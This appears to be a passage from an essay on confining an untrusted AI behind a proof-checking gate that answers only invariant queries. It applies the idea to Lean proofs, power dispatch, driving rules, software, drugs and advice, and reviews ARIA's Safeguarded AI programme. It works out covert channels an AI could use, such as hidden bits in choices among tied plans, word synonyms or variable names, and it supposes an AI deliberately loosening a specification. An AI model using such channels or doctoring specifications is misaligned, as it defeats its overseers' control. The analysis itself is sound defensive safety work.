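Mathematics suits the box best. The operator states a theorem, the AI submits a proof, and the gate runs a proof checker and returns "true" if the proof passes. The AI can only succeed or fail, so it sends at most one bit per theorem, however long its proof is.

Proofs by AI can be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem in her own work only needs to know that it is true.

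Lean's logic treats proofs in much the same way. Under a rule called proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same statement count as equal, so in the box's terms, all proofs of a theorem are equivalent solutions. One proof that there is a prime number between 10 and 20 might give 11 as its example, and another might give 13. No function defined in Lean's logic can read the example out of a proof, because it would return 11 for the first proof and 13 for the second, and since the proofs are equal, 11 would have to equal 13.

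An operator who wants the prime itself has to ask for a number and a proof that it is a prime between 10 and 20. Lean treats the number as data, and the AI's choice among the four primes can carry two bits of information.

Proof irrelevance also rules out the questions that would help a mathematician understand the proof. "Which lemmas does it use?" and "What is the main idea?" have different answers for different proofs, so they are not invariant. Mathematicians valued Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely for its methods, and they would have learned none of these from the answer "true". A user can ask whether a particular lemma is true, but she has to come up with the lemma herself.

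The operator must also control the definitions and axioms, since an AI that can change them can prove something else under the same name. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model exploited a bug in Lean's core. A tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

### Running a power grid

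Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts for the next hour and has three power stations. Station A can supply up to 60 megawatts at £20 per megawatt-hour, B up to 50 at £35, and C up to 40 at £50. The specification asks for the cheapest plan. If the stations supply a, b and c megawatts, the cost in pounds is

20a + 35b + 50c = 3,500 − 15a + 15c,

because b = 100 − a − c. The cost is lowest when a is as large as possible and c is zero. The only optimum is therefore 60 megawatts from A, 40 from B and none from C, at £2,600. The gate can check this with the same line of algebra. When the user asks for the next action, the AI has no influence over the reply except by failing to supply a plan.

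If C's price falls to £35, the same as B's, the total cost is £2,600 however the remaining 40 megawatts are split between B and C. There are 41 ways to split them in whole megawatts, so the AI's choice can carry log₂ 41, or about 5.4, bits. If it makes a similar choice every hour, it can send about 129 bits a day, compared with the two bits that Dalrymple thought might be acceptable.

The operator can remove this freedom with a tie-breaking rule, such as "use B before C". If she instead declares all the splits equivalent, the gate would not reveal how much B should produce, but it could reveal that A should produce 60 megawatts and that B and C should produce a combined 40, which the user would divide herself.

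Tolerances also let the AI choose among acceptable plans. At the original prices, a gate that accepted any plan within 1% of the lowest cost would allow three whole-megawatt plans, because moving one megawatt from A to B or from B to C adds only £15. Large optimisation problems often need such tolerances, since finding the exact optimum can take too long.

Carrying out the plan reveals it to the user, who after 24 hours has seen every instruction for the day. If there was no storm, though, she may not know how the controller would have reacted to one.

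Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, listed real-time power dispatch among the possible demonstrations for his research programme. He also wanted each AI controller to have a backup with stronger safety guarantees, to take over if the main controller failed its safety check. If the AI were boxed, a backup would keep the power supply running when the AI submitted no acceptable plan. But the user would see the switch to the backup, so an AI that could trigger it every hour could send the user up to one bit per hour by choosing whether to do so.

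It is harder to ensure that the specification describes the real grid. Suppose the line from station A can safely carry only 50 megawatts, but the specification omits this limit. The 60-megawatt plan is still the only optimum, so the gate accepts it, and the line overloads even though the AI had no choice between plans. With the limit included, A and B supply 50 megawatts each, and the town pays £150 more.

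### Do formal driving rules describe real roads?

Dalrymple's 2024 comment appeared under an online post that prompted a dispute about this kind of gap. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that proofs can make physical systems safer even though the proofs depend on a model of the world. It proposes combining verified low-level software, sensors with known failure rates, and a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident, such as keeping a safe distance. The AI could drive, but a simple, proven program would block any action that broke the rules.

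A commenter named Oliver called this a "total misrepresentation" of what RSS proves. A car might misjudge its braking distance on a slippery road, misread the road layout, or have to leave the marked road to get around an obstruction. He first complained that the rules did not mention pedestrians, then acknowledged that the RSS paper covers them, but only briefly and, as he reads it, by assuming that they follow the rules too. He thinks the theorem holds in "an extremely simplified toy world" and that the crucial question is whether it carries over to real roads.

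The author replied that he was claiming only that a car following the rules will not cause accidents. He said nobody expects a human driver to avoid every pedestrian who jumps out from behind an obstacle, and a system that had to prevent all harm would need the power of a "universal dictator". He also pointed out that the RSS paper gives pedestrians priority on residential streets and requires a car to be able to brake without coming within 50 centimetres of them. But he accepted that his post was wrong to say rule-following cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were incorrect, and he changed "have" to "cause".

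Other commenters questioned whether "cause" is clear enough to use. One wrote that if a car slides on ice, the city might be at fault for not salting the road. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would have to detect without error when it encounters something new. He suggested the words "modulo assumptions", which the author added to the title, and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.

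The narrower claim is reasonable, and a proof that a car will not cause certain kinds of accident would be valuable. But Oliver's objection matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a gate. The gate can enforce only the rules it has, and a passenger wants to avoid a crash no matter who is to blame.

One commenter doubted that the gate could work, expecting it either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author thought limiting speed and distance would be enough for most of the rules. But rules this loose would leave the AI plenty of room to send messages. If it could choose between two permitted speeds ten times a second, it could send 36,000 bits an hour to anyone measuring the car's speed.

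### Software

Running a program on an input is a query, and the output is the answer. Users of online services already work this way, sending data to a server without seeing its code. If the specification fixes the correct output for every input, all acceptable programs give the same answers, no matter how the AI writes them.

Decompressing a file suits query-only access because only one result is correct. When compressing a file, many different outputs can decompress to the same original. An AI that writes the compressor can therefore hide a message in every file the compressor produces, even if the gate has a proof that each one decompresses correctly.

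Checking software against a specification has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

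The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for each program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. It also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code meets the format's published specification.

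Proving that a program never crashes constrains its output very little. A program that prints a message of the AI's choosing and then exits normally would pass. The gate can limit what the AI sends only if it has a specification of what the program should return.

Such specifications are hard to complete. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website that applies the same discount twice doesn't crash, and a gate can't reject it if the specification has no rule against doing so.

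Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat also depends on taste. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Even proofs about compiled code depend on models of the processor and operating system that people have to trust.

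Even with a complete specification, query-only access works only for software that can run on the operator's machine. A car's braking software can't wait for a reply from a distant server, so the code has to be installed in the car.

### Drugs

Query-only access cannot keep a drug's design hidden if people are to make and use the drug. A user who keeps asking for the next step in making it will have the recipe after a few dozen answers, and a chemist can also work out the structure from a sample. Questions that reveal less, such as the molecule's weight, do not help anyone make it.

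The specification is another obstacle, because the gate can check whether a molecule obeys simple chemical rules but not whether it is safe and effective in people. The driving post called fully modelling the human body and its interaction with a new pathogen "effectively impossible". A laboratory can test the molecule and sign the results, but it must receive the AI's design first.

The AI's choice of molecule can carry a lot of information. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 are common, so freely choosing the amino acid at each of 100 positions would carry about 432 bits. Tests that reject almost every chain greatly reduce that number, but nobody knows how many acceptable chains remain. The molecule also acts on the body of anyone who takes it.

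Planning the supply of an existing drug suits query-only access much better. A factory manager can ask how many doses to send to each hospital, and a program can check the plan against stocks, deadlines and storage limits. Dalrymple's programme explored pharmaceutical logistics as one of its applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

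### Advice and writing

No program can decide whether advice is wise or a letter is well written, so the gate cannot check such solutions. The operator also cannot define which solutions are equivalent, because two letters with the same facts can differ in tone and emphasis, which may matter most to the reader.

The user also needs the text itself. If one word in ten of a 300-word letter has an equally good synonym, the AI can hide 30 bits in those word choices alone, and it can influence the reader much more through what it chooses to write about.

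The operator can still use a short list of answers people wrote in advance, but then the user gets no new ideas and no reasons for the choice, which are often why people ask for advice.

### When the specification is wrong

Christiano noted that even a canonical solution may be harmful if most solutions are. If 900 of 1,000 acceptable plans would cause a disaster, a fair random draw picks one of them 90% of the time. Taking the choice of solution away from the AI therefore helps only to the extent that the specification already excludes harmful solutions.

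Asking for the best plan can be worse than drawing one at random. Safety margins usually cost money, so if the specification leaves one out, the cheapest plan is likely to use it up. In the grid example, many costlier plans would have sent less than 50 megawatts down the weak line, but the single cheapest plan overloaded it.

AI can help people write specifications, but it makes mistakes that a proof checker cannot catch. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Researchers gave an AI tool the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool translated the statement into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version was provable even though the original statement was false.

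Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they draw on several outside studies. In one, an AI agent got 89.5% of its translations of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program.

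These were apparently honest mistakes. An untrusted AI that wrote its own specification could make similar changes deliberately, to leave itself more choices or to permit a harmful plan. Such an AI should therefore not write the specification, or if it does, people should examine every line. Examining a specification can take more skill than checking a proof.

Engineers can't directly state some requirements in the languages they use to write specifications. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, warns against expecting too much from TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time. TLA+ represents each possible run of a system as a sequence of states, and engineers can state rules about a single run, such as "at most one traffic light is ever green". They can't state noninterference this way because it compares two runs, but they can get around this by modelling two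 copies of the system side by side.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort to put AI behind formal specifications is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. In his 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", which would use AI for three jobs:

- helping experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, together with a specification of safety
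- searching for a proof that a controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit in that model
- training the controller so that such proofs are easier to find.

A small, formally verified program would check the proofs. If a proof was too hard to find, Dalrymple was willing to consider the record of a randomised calculation instead. The checker would confirm that the random numbers used in the calculation matched a public source, to ensure that the AI had not picked them.

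The programme aimed to show that such a system could outperform existing operations and be more robust in at least one narrow field, in an application worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He estimated that they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and captured more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

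This plan changed because of progress in AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped a competition for machine-learning funding. He now expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing models and checking proofs.

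ARIA later cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that the plan changed partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions.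 The programme is therefore developing ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

No part of the programme appears to have built an interactive box. The gatekeeper checks a controller and then deploys it without hiding it from its users. One of the eight cybersecurity projects concerns containing AI agents, and Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a way to share evidence without exposing private information. Neither is the same as hiding a solution and answering only invariant queries about it.

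### Releasing the checked solution in full

An alternative to query-only access is to check the AI's solution and publish it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it does not matter if the AI "hallucinates", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. Once a proof passes, he would prefer the AI's code to code written by hand.

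This is a strong argument for honest mistakes, and full release has practical advantages. People can run the solution anywhere, repair it, learn from it and notice what the specification missed. For example, an engineer who saw the full grid plan might notice the overloaded line. With query-only access, the operator has to keep a machine running and users have to prove that their queries are invariant. If the AI also runs under encryption, finding the solution can take thousands of times longer.

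Releasing the full solution also gives the AI more room for messages. If each of the 13 million lines in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem left one free yes-or-no choice, such as which of two names to give a variable, the file could carry a message of about 1.6 megabytes. Mathematicians might reasonably accept this risk to learn how the proof works, but they lose nothing by keeping the proof in the box if they only want to use the theorem.

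Hiding the solution helps most when the AI has much more freedom in how it writes the solution than in what the solution does. A controller for the three power stations might have thousands of lines of code, enough to hold a long message, while each of its hourly instructions has only one correct value. Keeping the code in the box stops the message from reaching the user without changing the instructions. Hiding the hourly plan itself gains almost nothing, because the user sees all of it anyway.

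An operator can sometimes publish a cleaned version of the solution instead of keeping it hidden. A trusted program can delete comments, rename variables by a fixed rule and put independent parts in a standard order. This removes the easiest places to hide a message while leaving the solution readable. The AI can still send a message through its choice of method, so the operator has to decide whether being able to inspect and repair the solution is worth that risk.
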